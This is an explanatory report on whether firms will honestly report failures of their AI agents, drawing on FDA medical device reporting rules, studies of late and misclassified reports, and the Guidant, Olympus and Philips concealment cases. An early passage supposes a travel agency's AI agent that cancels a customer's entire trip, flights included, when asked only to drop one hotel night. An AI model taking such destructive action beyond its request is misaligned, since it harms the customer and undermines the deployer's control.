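# Will companies report their AI agents' failures honestly? Evidence from medical device reporting

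## What counts as honest reporting, and how US device reporting works

Incident reporting means telling a regulator, a customer or the public that a product has failed. It usually depends on the manufacturer, because the manufacturer holds the design documents, test results and complaints, and employs the engineers who can work out what happened. The manufacturer also usually has the most to lose from a report, which may lead to a recall, lawsuits and lost sales. A failure that nobody outside hears about does the company little harm, at least for a while.

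Makers of medical devices in the United States have faced this conflict under a legal duty to report for four decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first published its reporting rule for devices in September 1984, and the duty took effect that December. By contrast, the first company accounts of AI agents doing damage date from 2025 and 2026. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. The much longer device record is evidence of what companies do when the party that knows most about a failure also stands to lose from it.

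Agent failures add a complication because the fault may lie with the vendor, the deployer or the model. Suppose a customer asks a travel agency's AI agent to drop Tuesday night from a hotel stay, and the agent cancels the whole trip, including flights. The vendor, the company that builds and supplies the agent, may have left out a step that asks for confirmation before a cancellation. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions and instructions, is the travel agency. It may have let the agent cancel flights when the job only required editing hotel dates. The model, the trained AI system inside the agent, may have misread a clear request even though the vendor and the agency both followed their procedures. With medical devices, the manufacturer corresponds to the vendor and the hospital to the deployer. An ordinary infusion pump has no counterpart to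 the model, so the device rules only partly carry over to agents.

If the agency complains, the vendor can answer that the agent stayed within the permissions the agency gave it. That answer may be true, but it omits the missing confirmation step.

### Four tests, and four ways to fail them

A report is honest if the company files it on time, includes what it knew and could reasonably have found out, and gives the right cause. A vendor that tells the travel agency within the hour that "a booking changed in error" has reported on time but hasn't explained the error.

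A failed test also does not prove that a company lied. A company lies when it states what it knows to be false or conceals an event that it knows it must report. But a vendor that never opens the transcript (the stored record of the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions) can sincerely write that it found no fault in the model. Another vendor may not know about the failure because the travel agency refunded the customer and told nobody. A third may read the rule narrowly and decide that a cancelled trip is not an "incident", since the cancellation tool worked as designed.

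All of this can look the same to outsiders, who see either no report or one with little detail. But the remedies differ. A deadline does not help when the company never heard of the event, and a penalty for false statements does not apply to a company that deliberately avoided finding out.

### Who must report what

Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the US rules for medical device reporting. It requires reports from manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities", which are mainly hospitals but include nursing homes and outpatient clinics. It does not cover physicians' offices, and distributors only have to keep records.

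Manufacturers' main duty is to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines an injury as serious if it threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such damage. A device malfunctions if it fails to meet its specifications, which include every claim on its label, or otherwise fails to perform as intended. Manufacturers must report a malfunction even if it hurt nobody, provided that a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. This rule covers some near misses. For example, a manufacturer would probably have to report a pump that stopped without sounding its alarm while a nurse happened to be watching.

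Each party has its own recipients and deadline. The recipients below come from *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, a page on openFDA, the FDA's public data service. The ten-day limit for hospitals comes from MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
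| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

A hospital sends its serious-injury reports to the manufacturer, and to the FDA only when it does not know who made the device. The FDA therefore depends largely on manufacturers to pass on these reports about their own devices.

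The manufacturer's 30 days to report begin when it receives or otherwise becomes aware of the information, "from any source", according to the June 2026 text of *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. Any employee's knowledge counts, so the 30 days begin even if a sales representative hears about a death over lunch at a hospital. The information doesn't have to be proof. Even an opinion may "reasonably suggest" a reportable event, according to the February 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal rules.

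A manufacturer must report within five working days if the FDA has asked it for such reports, or if events require remedial action, beyond routine maintenance, to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. In the second case, the five days start only when someone who supervises regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose job is to collect and report adverse events, becomes aware that the action is necessary. That awareness can come from a trend analysis as well as from a single event, so the five days start later if the manufacturer is slow to recognise a pattern.

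Besides filing a report, the manufacturer must investigate each event and evaluate its cause. It must submit everything "reasonably known" to it, which covers what it already has, what it could learn by contacting the hospital or other initial reporter, and what it could learn by analysing or testing the device. It must fill any gaps in the hospital's report, or explain why it can't and describe what it tried. If missing information turns up later, it must send a supplementary report.

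Under Part 803, a manufacturer cannot claim ignorance of a complaint that one of its own employees heard, or excuse itself by saying it never examined a device that it could have examined. It is harder to stop a manufacturer from reading the rules narrowly, because words such as "reasonably" and "likely" call for judgment, and the manufacturer makes that judgment first. The manufacturer also runs the investigation. Part 803 does not routinely require an independent investigation by people whom the company does not direct and cannot overrule.

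### Clauses that bear on the cause

Manufacturers must report a death even if they blame the user for it. The rule's definition of "caused or contributed" covers any death or serious injury in which the device was or may have been a factor, including events that result from user error, malfunction, or poor design, manufacture or labelling. If a nurse enters ten times the intended dose into a pump and the patient dies, the manufacturer has to report the death even though the pump delivered what the nurse entered. User errors are included because they "often reflect problems with device labeling, the user interface" or other parts of the design, according to FDA guidance quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

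Under the guidance, if nobody has died or been seriously injured, a manufacturer need not report an event that it decides was solely the result of user error, with no other performance problem. It should still keep the supporting information in its complaint files. So if a colleague catches the tenfold dose in time, the FDA may never hear of it. Use error means an act or omission by the user that leads to an unintended result without a device malfunction. The category is disputed, and in these cases the manufacturer decides whether it applies, despite having an interest in the answer. An equivalent exception for AI agents would let a vendor leave out every near miss that it blamed on the deployer's instructions.

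Section 803.16 of the rule, which the FDA reproduces in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, allows a company to submit a report and still deny that the device, the company or its employees caused or contributed to the event. This presumably makes companies more willing to file early, since a cautious lawyer has less reason to hold a report back until the cause is certain. But it also means that a report establishes little more than suspicion. The clause's protection is also limited. The law firm Morgan Lewis warned companies in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that better search tools may encourage plaintiffs' lawyers and advocacy groups to run their own analyses of the reports and raise new questions.

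According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.803.20*, a company does not have to report a death or serious injury if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgment to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to it. The company also does not have to report a malfunction that such a person would not expect to do serious harm if it happened again. Physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers all qualify.

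There is a good case for this exemption, because very ill patients often die with devices attached, and recording every such death would make it harder to find those that a device may have caused or contributed to. But the clause does not require the qualified person to be independent of the company, and the company keeps the information behind the decision in its own files. Someone searching the public database cannot tell whether a decision not to report was sound or merely suited the company, because neither kind leaves an entry.

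### What MAUDE holds

The public database is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and its master file held about 23.6 million records through 2025. Most of the rule concerns mandatory reports, but MAUDE also contains voluntary ones from clinicians, patients and consumers. Manufacturers and importers must file electronically, while hospitals may still use paper, according to the FDA's *eMDR*.

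A typical entry gives the type of event, codes for the device problem and the effect on the patient, a description of what happened, and the manufacturer's comments. It may also show whether the manufacturer evaluated the device. How far can an outsider apply the four tests with this material?

Timeliness is the easiest to check because MAUDE has fields for the date the manufacturer became aware of the event and the date the FDA received the first report. Researchers who compared such dates found that only 71% of reports were on time, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news outlet. Completeness is harder to judge, partly because the FDA removes trade secrets and personal details before publication, so the public version may contain less than the company filed.

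MAUDE mostly contains the reporter's own account of what caused an event. In reports that the FDA received between 29 April and 27 August 2026, the fourth most common problem code was "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem", with 72,988 entries in the openFDA data. Many of those entries may be correct, since a device can be present at a death without having contributed to it. But the code alone does not show how thoroughly the manufacturer looked for a problem. Events that nobody reported are not in MAUDE, so finding them requires other sources, such as hospital records or court files.

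The database cannot give failure rates either, because it doesn't record how often each product is used. If one pump had 200 reports from a million uses and another had 50 from ten thousand, the second would look safer from MAUDE alone, even though it had 25 times as many reports per use.

The count of failures is also unreliable. Hospitals and companies leave events out. When a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the FDA's files hold four records of it. Conversely, a manufacturer can cover several events in one summary report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), an article for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes a study in *The BMJ* that found 11% of summary reports wrongly gave the number of events as one. That error alone hid nearly 12,000 adverse events.

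Trends over time are also hard to interpret. The FDA's files contain 53,114 device records for 2000 and 2,888,001 for 2025, roughly 54 times as many. More devices in use, better compliance and more dangerous products would all push the number up. So would a change in what the FDA puts in the database. Until 2019 it kept a large class of summary reports out of MAUDE, and KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* reported more than 480,000 injuries and malfunctions in that class for 2017 alone. The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates, track them over time or compare devices.

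### The change of database in 2026

The FDA is replacing MAUDE with a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. It launched the platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), on 11 March 2026 and listed MAUDE among the databases that AEMS would replace in May. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) pointed out in *A Medical Device Manufacturer’s First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* that AEMS is largely a new name for the agency's existing drug database. The move from MAUDE ran late. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements* set 27 July as the date for connecting the device-reporting system to AEMS, after an outage of several days, and in late July the agency's download page still described the transfer of MAUDE data as planned for 2026.

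The change could be a real improvement for people who read the reports. A MAUDE search covers ten years and returns at most 500 records, whereas AEMS offers charts, comparisons across products and, according to Morgan Lewis, reports going back to 1986. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals have the same duties as before, and the evidence has the same limits. The FDA cautions that AEMS contains duplicate, incomplete and unverified reports, that a report does not establish what caused an event, and that nobody can calculate rates from the data.

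## Late, undated and misclassified reports to the FDA

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, March 2025) found that only 71% of device reports were on time. The researchers counted the days from when the manufacturer was notified of an event to when the FDA received the report, for 4,432,548 reports received between 1 September 2019 and 31 December 2022. The reports came from 3,028 manufacturers and concerned 88,448 devices. The researchers used only initial reports, so a supplement that properly arrived months later did not count as late.

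BMJ Group, which publishes the journal in which the study appeared, gives these counts:

| Time between the manufacturer's notification and the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

News coverage often overstated the result. BMJ Group's press release opened with "over 1.2 million" reports that missed the deadline, and HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* said about 3 in 10 did. Both figures count the 685,094 undated reports as late, along with the 600,497 that were demonstrably late. The paper makes the weaker but correct claim that nearly a third were "not demonstrably submitted" in time, wording that MacKenzie (2025) quoted in *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were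 Submitted Past Regulatory Deadline*.

MAUDE doesn't show how many of the undated reports were late. Some had no notification date, and others had an impossible one, such as a date after the FDA received the report. Of the 4.4 million reports, 13.6% were late if all the undated ones were on time, 29% if all of them were late, and 16% if they were late as often as the dated ones. A company that knows it has missed the deadline has a reason to leave the date blank, but careless data entry could also explain a missing date. The researchers recommended that the FDA require the date in electronic submissions.

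Other weaknesses in the data probably make late reporting look rarer than it was. MAUDE does not indicate which reports were due within five working days, as MedTech Dive noted, so an urgent report that took three weeks counts as on time. Companies supply the notification date themselves and may get it wrong. Events that companies had not reported by the end of 2022 are missing from the data.

### Deaths, injuries and high-risk devices

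Manufacturers filed 7.4% of death reports late (1,004 of 13,587), compared with 12.8% of injury reports (198,051 of 1,552,268) and 14.0% of malfunction reports (401,442 of 2,866,693). These shares count undated reports as on time, so the comparison could be skewed if one kind of report lacked dates more often than the others.

One possible reason companies report deaths faster is that a death is easy to recognise as reportable, while a malfunction that hurt nobody requires them to judge what would happen if it occurred again. Another is that hospitals also report deaths directly to the FDA, so a manufacturer that delays risks being contradicted by a document the agency already has. For a malfunction, the manufacturer may be the FDA's only source. The data fit both explanations. Whatever the reason, companies met the deadline more often for the most serious events, which supports the researchers'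 view that reporting on time is feasible.

Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on class III devices, the FDA's highest risk class, were late, compared with 6.9% of those on class I devices, the lowest. Failures of high-risk devices may take longer to investigate, for instance because an implant is still inside the patient. Makers of these devices may also have more to lose from a recall. But a few products accounted for so many of the late reports that one company's backlog could change the figure for a whole class, so the gap is weak evidence about how makers of high-risk devices generally behave.

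### Three manufacturers and thirteen devices

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Becton Dickinson (BD) had 25.2% (roughly 151,000 reports), Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1% (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Thirteen devices accounted for 50.4% of the late reports. The products with the most late reports included BD's infusion pumps, Abbott's glucose monitors and Medtronic's insulin pumps.

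Large companies sell more devices and file more reports, so having many late reports does not by itself make a company unusually slow. Medical Device Network reported that the average late rate per manufacturer was 23.4%. That average gives a firm with ten reports the same weight as a firm with a hundred thousand. Since it is well above the 13.6% for all reports together, manufacturers with few reports must on the whole have been late more often than those with many. Lateness was therefore common across the industry, even though three companies produced most of the volume. Small firms may lack staff who know the rules, and it is hard to see a shared strategy of concealment among so many separate companies.

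BD spokesperson Troy Kirkpatrick told MedTech Dive that the company's reports resulted from an inspection in March 2020. He said that BD reviewed 2 million service records from 2018 onwards in connection with the inspection, found the events in those records, and had not delayed reports of customer complaints. The company has since improved its IT and quality management systems.

If this is right, BD's own service records contained evidence of failures, but the company did not recognise them as reportable until it looked again. That is a lesser fault than knowingly withholding reports, but the FDA still lacked the information, and BD's account suggests that the company looked only because of the inspection. BD's reports counted as late under Everhart and colleagues' method because BD entered notification dates well before the filing dates. If it had entered the date on which it reviewed the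 records, the same reports would have counted as on time. Ranking companies by lateness may therefore partly penalise those that were candid about their dates.

### Why late reports arrive together

Manufacturers often filed late reports in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of the late reports in the study, or about 42,000. Its maker had been filing reports steadily and on time, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device.

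Late reports might bunch around a recall because a company deliberately held them back until the recall made secrecy pointless. They might also bunch because the company had judged a fault to be minor, discovered during the recall investigation that it was dangerous, and reopened its old complaints. In an interview for the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart said the bunching suggests that manufacturers "might be sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way". Complaint files might show which explanation is right, because they can record when staff first marked an event as reportable, but the dates in a public database are not enough to tell. Evidence of accumulated complaints exposed Philips's delay over its breathing machines.

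Late reporting has the same effect on other people whatever the company's motive. Until the recall, a doctor who looked up that glucose monitor in MAUDE would have seen only the reports filed on time, and might have concluded that the device had far fewer problems than its maker had on file. The FDA would have had the same incomplete information. Everhart told Schneider that the agency "can't really stop it until after it happens" when so much late reporting comes in spikes.

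To explain lateness in general, the researchers suggested that manufacturers may knowingly withhold information or may need time to verify an event and gather details. Verification is a poor explanation for most of the late reports, because two-thirds of them took more than 180 days and the rules let a company file before it has settled the cause. It could well explain a report that arrives on day 40.

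Companies sometimes say that the rules were unclear or had changed. When DexCom, which makes glucose monitors, received an FDA warning letter about its reporting, it attributed the alleged violations to "recent updates" in draft guidance. According to Citeline's *DexCom Hit With FDA Warning Letter For Adverse Event Deficiencies*, the FDA said that this misstated the letter and that it does not take enforcement action over how a company applies guidance.

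Everhart and colleagues could not determine why manufacturers reported late or whether the delays harmed patients, but they stressed that the regulations do not permit late reporting for any reason. The industry has said little in reply beyond BD's statement, and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, did not respond to HealthDay. *Data and Code for "Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers"* (Everhart, 2025) contains the material needed to rebuild the study's figures, so companies that dispute the numbers can check them.

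### Deaths filed under other categories

A report filed on time can still mislead if it is in the wrong category. The filer classifies the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". The FDA requires the death category whenever the device may have played a part in a patient's death, and also when nobody knows why the patient died.

*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) looked for deaths that reporters had classified as something else or had not classified. The researchers used a language-processing program to search the written descriptions in MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms that suggested a death, such as "patient expired". The program found 290,141 reports with such terms. Reporters had classified 151,145 of these as deaths, and the other 139,000 or so were in other categories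 or had none. The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 of those other reports, because a description can contain one of the terms when nobody has died.

The patient had died in 23% of the reports the researchers read. Applying that share to the whole remainder gives about 31,552 reports of deaths under other headings. Together with the 151,145 reports in the death category, that makes about 182,700 reports of deaths, of which 17% were misclassified (95% confidence interval 16% to 19%). Journalists have confused the two percentages. ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds*, for example, gave 23% as the share of all death reports that were misclassified, but that share is 17%.

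An earlier, smaller study of individual devices had found the same problem. For the MitraClip, an implant that repairs a leaking heart valve, reporters had classified 97 of 392 patient deaths (24.7%) as injuries or malfunctions, according to Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter*.

A report's category matters because it helps determine whether anyone at the FDA reads it. Lalani and colleagues wrote that the agency routinely reviews all reports of deaths but not all reports of injuries or malfunctions. The FDA disputed this, telling MedTech Dive that it reviews every report. The two sides may mean different things by "review". Madris Kinard, a former FDA official who co-authored the study and whose company supplied the search software, said the agency was receiving about 150,000 device reports a month in 2021, up from about 65,000 in 2014. Staff are unlikely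 to have given each one the attention they give a report of a death.

The agency also objected that the word "death" in a description does not make the event a reportable death. Many of the reports concerned class III devices, which doctors often use in patients who may well die of their underlying illness. Mechanical heart pumps accounted for 13.3% of the reports that the program picked out, more than any other device, and a heart pump can have a harmless fault in a patient who later dies of heart failure. Kinard accepted that a mislabelled report does not always mean that an unsafe device killed the patient. So 31,552 is an estimate of deaths reported outside the death category, and some of those reports may have been classified correctly. The objection is fair but limited, since severe illness does not remove the duty to use the death category when the cause of death is unknown.

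Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, which Lalani and colleagues called a possible conflict of interest. A company that wanted less scrutiny would have a reason to choose "malfunction". Reports could also be misclassified without any intent to mislead. One of the phrases in the search was "patient later expired", and an employee might have filed an injury report while the patient was alive, or worked from a complaint form that already said "injury", and never changed the category. Lalani and colleagues did not establish how often misclassification was deliberate or innocent.

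These misfiled deaths also affect the figures on lateness. Everhart and colleagues sorted reports by the category that the reporter chose, so they counted a death filed as a malfunction as a malfunction. Their finding that 7.4% of death reports were late covers only the deaths that companies labelled as deaths, and companies that label deaths correctly may also be the ones that file on time.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

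Everhart and colleagues argued that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to think the FDA tolerates late reports. The agency's powers range from warning letters to product seizures and criminal prosecution. In a warning letter, the FDA alleges violations and demands corrections, but doesn't impose a fine. It issued 59 warning letters about devices in 2025, up from 45 in 2024, and alleged violations of the reporting rules in 23 of the 59, according to the law firm Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026).

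Twelve of the 2025 letters went to makers and sellers of breast binders, mostly for failing to register, so the increase is weak evidence about reporting. Without them the total would be 47, about the same as the year before. Over a longer period, the FDA has clearly become more active. ECA's *FDA Warning Letter Statistics on Medical Devices in the Past Fiscal Year* counted 44 letters in the year to September 2025, compared with 11 to 21 a year in the late 2010s and early 2020s.

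Some of the recent letters concern companies that failed to collect or process complaints properly. In late 2025 the FDA cited one company for not reviewing complaints that customers had left on e-commerce sites. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *All the Small Things*, in June 2026 the FDA accused the maker of a smart bassinet of failing to report corrections and removals and of "complaint bundling", which presumably means combining separate complaints in one record. A company that handles complaints in these ways may never consider whether to report them.

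The FDA went further in its December 2025 letter to Meridian Bioscience, which makes the LeadCare systems for testing blood for lead. It alleged that Meridian had failed to submit required adverse event reports, and asked for a yearly expert audit of the company's manufacturing and quality systems. It also asked the chief executive to certify that he or she had read the expert's report and that the company had started or completed every correction in it. This makes it harder for senior management to claim later that they didn't know about the problems. In another case, which RAPS reported in May 2025, the FDA cited a company for lacking proper reporting procedures, among other violations, and moved to refuse its devices entry to the United States.

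In the first half of 2026, the FDA focused mostly on problems other than reporting. By early September it had posted twelve letters from April to June. Eleven of them alleged that companies lacked clearance or approval for a product, a change or a new use, according to Covington, and four cited problems with complaint files. For January to March, Covington found complaint-file violations in six of seventeen letters, three of which dated from 2025.

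Enforcement also depends on staff. The US government laid off about 180 employees of the FDA's device centre in February 2025 and later reinstated some of them. Everhart expected the cuts to mainly affect monitoring of products already in use, because manufacturers' fees pay for many of the staff who review new devices.

Several researchers would prefer a system that relies less on companies. Everhart and colleagues proposed putting each device's unique identifier into insurance claims and electronic health records, so that the FDA could look for harm without waiting for a manufacturer to report it. In *From Registry to Reality*, Holtzman and Redberg (2025) also called for continued investment in this kind of active surveillance, and for using AI to find patterns of harm in large or unstructured databases.

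## Reports kept from the regulator or the public

Guidant, Olympus and Philips each had evidence of dangerous failures that the FDA lacked, in Philips's case for about a decade. Guilty pleas and an inspection report show what staff at these companies knew at the time, which is rarely clear from MAUDE.

### Guidant's Ancure stent graft

Surgeons used the Ancure Endograft System to treat abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. They inserted the graft through the groin on a delivery system, which sometimes jammed inside the patient. EndoVascular Technologies (EVT), a Californian subsidiary of the device company Guidant, made the system. The FDA approved Ancure in September 1999, and EVT withdrew it in March 2001.

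In that time EVT filed 172 reports with the FDA. When it pleaded guilty in June 2003, it admitted that it should have filed another 2,628, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2003). So EVT, which had sold 7,632 units of the product, had reported about 6% of the events it was required to report. The unreported events included 12 deaths and 57 emergencies in which surgeons had to switch to a more invasive operation.

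EVT knew about the failures. One of the company's sales representatives attended every operation, as the FDA's approval required, and the company repeatedly tabulated the failures and sent the figures to its own officials. An AI vendor that stores its agents' transcripts would know about as much about their failures. The FDA's condition ensured that EVT learned of failures, but it didn't ensure that EVT reported them.

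The sales representatives also taught surgeons an untested way to free a jammed device by breaking its handle and pulling out the catheters one by one. If this worked, the surgeon avoided the more invasive operation, which EVT would have had to report. After a patient died in a case where the technique was used, some employees concluded that the company had to inform the FDA. It did not, and the representatives kept describing the technique to surgeons. In July 2000, an FDA inspector asked for every complaint about one type of malfunction. EVT lied by handing over a list of 55 when it knew of hundreds, and it pleaded guilty to a separate charge of making false statements.

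Seven employees exposed the missing reports in an anonymous letter to the FDA in October 2000. The FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003* also mentions a second anonymous letter and an inquiry from Senator Edward Kennedy's office. An investigation that EVT authorised found some of the allegations accurate, and in March 2001 the company told the FDA that 2,623 reports were missing.

Guidant made little attempt to excuse the conduct. According to BioWorld, its chief executive, Ronald Dollens, said that EVT had the information and "intentionally failed to report it", and that people who should have known better had shown poor judgment. CBS News' *Medical Firm Hid Surgery Flaws* reported that when the judge asked a vice president how it had happened, he replied, "We did not do the right thing". Guidant did stress that prosecutors had charged EVT and not the parent company, and its general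 counsel said that only about 5% of Ancure patients had faced serious consequences, in line with the clinical results behind the approval. Even if that is right, surgeons needed to know how often the delivery system jammed and what to do when it did.

EVT paid $92.4 million, including $49 million to settle claims that Medicare and other public programmes had paid for illegally sold devices. In 2010 Guidant itself pleaded guilty to making a false statement to the FDA about one defibrillator and failing to notify it of a safety correction to other defibrillators. The plea agreement set a penalty of more than $296 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The judge rejected that agreement, and the eventual sentence required Guidant to send quarterly reports to the probation office and accept unannounced inspections of its records, the department announced.

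### Olympus's duodenoscopes

Olympus left out fewer reports than Guidant, but those reports contained vital information. A duodenoscope is a flexible, lighted tube that doctors pass into the top of the small intestine, then clean and reuse on other patients. In 2012, about 30 patients at three European hospitals had infections connected to Olympus's TJF-Q180V duodenoscope, about 22 of them at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other eight at two hospitals in France.

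Olympus filed initial reports on the Dutch outbreak and one of the French ones, but not on the other, which involved five patients. It also failed to file the required supplementary reports on the two outbreaks it had reported. In the summer of 2012 it had obtained a report on the scope from an independent expert at Delft University of Technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes*, the expert found cracks, corners and crevices in the tip that could harbour bacteria and were very hard to clean, and recommended an immediate investigation of all such scopes. Only three of Olympus's reports were missing, but without them the FDA lacked a plausible explanation of how the infections spread.

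US law treats a device as misbranded if its maker has not filed the required reports, and shipping a misbranded device is a crime. Between August 2012 and October 2014, Olympus shipped hundreds of the scopes to US customers and made a gross profit of about $33 million on them. It did not warn the United States about the infection risk until 2015, after outbreaks in Seattle, Pittsburgh and Los Angeles, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Olympus settles federal scope investigation for $85M*.

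The Justice Department's announcement of the guilty pleas includes no explanation from Olympus. The federal prosecutor in New Jersey spoke of "a quest for profits". Investigators from several federal agencies built the case, and the department did not mention a whistleblower. Duodenoscopes had already drawn much official scrutiny, and FDA Law Blog's *Failure to File Adverse Event Reports Results in Criminal Pleas* (2018) suggested that this may be why the government pursued Olympus.

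In December 2018 the court fined Olympus $80 million and ordered it to forfeit another $5 million. The company had to pay for an independent expert to review its reporting for three years, and its president and board had to certify their own reviews to the government. Hisao Yabe, its former top regulatory official, pleaded guilty and admitted that he knew of the duty to send the FDA a supplementary report on the Dutch infections. He faced up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Skadden (2018), a law firm.

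### Philips's breathing machines

Philips used a polyester-based polyurethane foam to quieten its ventilators and its CPAP machines, which keep the airway open during sleep. The foam can crumble in heat and humidity, causing users to breathe in particles or chemicals. In June 2021 the company announced a recall that eventually covered about 15 million devices.

Complaints about black particles had begun in 2010, according to an investigation by ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. After the recall the FDA (2021) inspected the Philips plant near Pittsburgh, and its inspector pieced together what the company had learned and when:

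- In November 2015 the plant learned that another Philips business was replacing ventilator parts because of the foam. ProPublica placed that business in Japan.
- In August 2016 the foam supplier confirmed by email that the material was likely to degrade.
- In 2018 the company opened an investigation into its Trilogy ventilators and closed it after about ten weeks. Tests confirmed that heat and humidity broke the foam down, but Philips decided to keep using it in those ventilators.
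- From January 2020 senior managers discussed the foam at their review meetings.
- In January 2021 laboratory tests classed the foam as mutagenic, meaning that it can cause genetic changes in cells.

Because of the 2018 investigation, Philips told technicians to replace the foam in Trilogy ventilators during maintenance. The inspector objected that the company should have reported this to the FDA as a safety correction. Philips's evaluation that year had rated harm as unlikely, partly because a patient's airways would filter out the particles. But many people use a ventilator because their lungs are unhealthy. The inspector's findings are observations, not a final FDA ruling.

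The number of reports Philips withheld depends on which ones are counted. From 2011 to April 2021, Philips filed 30 reports that it linked to the foam, eight of them from the United States, according to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reports linked to the foam that Philips filed from 2011 to April 2021 | FDA |
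| 1,254 | Complaints from 2014 to April 2021 that Philips itself confirmed were about the foam | FDA |
| Over 3,700 | Complaints that Philips withheld over 11 years, by the journalists' count | ProPublica |
| Over 222,000 | Complaints since 2008 containing words such as "particles", "airway" or "black" | FDA |
| Over 116,000 | Reports that the FDA received after April 2021 | FDA |

The largest number is the weakest evidence because it came from a broad search, an objection summed up in the title of Medtech Insight's *‘A Very Broad Search’*. Philips's chief executive disputed the number, and the objection is fair, since people complain about the airway of a breathing machine for many reasons. The 116,000 later reports also don't show what Philips knew before the recall. Philips (2022) attributed the surge to its own public statements and the recall notice, and a later update from Philips (2022)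 said 93% of roughly the first 90,000 reports involved alleged malfunctions without serious injury.

The 1,254 complaints are harder for Philips to dismiss because its own staff confirmed them. The 30 reports equal about 2% of that number, although some complaints may not have legally required a report.

Philips told ProPublica that complaints about the foam had been limited, that it had evaluated them case by case, and that it realised only in early 2021 that the problem might be significant. It had decided that the complaints were not reportable, and later filed them "out of an abundance of caution". The FDA replied that the company had held many complaints it should have submitted. Philips also told MassDevice that the articles contained no new facts and that it disputed their account of events. It maintains that later tests of its CPAP machines found emissions within safety limits, so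 whether the foam made people ill remains in dispute.

The company's explanation is believable for the first few complaints, since black dust in one machine might be dirt. It is much harder to accept after April 2018, when a Philips engineer sent the supplier photographs of disintegrating foam and wrote that "this is not a good situation for our users". But some evidence suggests disorganisation. In early 2021 staff searched MAUDE for foam reports on Trilogy ventilators and found three. The company's file from 2018 listed 17 complaints, at least 14 of which had led to reports by Philips or someone else. A company carefully hiding the problem would presumably have kept better track of what it had disclosed.

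Philips itself disclosed the foam problem to investors and the FDA in April 2021, but the inspector and then the journalists exposed how long it had been receiving complaints. The journalists worked partly from reports that Philips had filed years late. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *With every breath* later counted at least 60,000 complaints that Philips and its sister companies had reported late since 2010, including complaints about other products.

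Philips agreed to pay at least $479 million to reimburse buyers and others for the cost of the machines. In April 2024 it agreed to pay $1.1 billion over injury claims, without admitting fault, and its shares rose more than 35% on the news (Fortune, 2024), evidently because investors had feared worse. The FDA announced that a federal court had also entered a consent decree, a binding agreement that settled the government's complaint that Philips had broken device law. Most recently, *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m* (Darroch, 2026) reported an agreement in principle with the Justice Department.

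### Reports that the FDA kept out of public view

Guidant, Olympus and Philips kept information from the FDA, but the FDA itself kept some manufacturers' information from the public under a programme called alternative summary reporting. From the late 1990s, a manufacturer could ask for an exemption from filing individual reports on events that the FDA considered well understood. If the FDA agreed, the manufacturer periodically sent it a spreadsheet with a line for each event. Manufacturers still had to report deaths individually. The FDA stored the spreadsheet data in an internal database and left it out of MAUDE, its public database.

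The FDA argued that reviewers learned little from another full report of a familiar complication, and that summaries gave them more time to look for new risks. That is a good reason to accept summaries, given how many reports arrive each month, but it does not explain why the public could not see them. A surgeon choosing between two products may not know about a complication that is familiar to the FDA.

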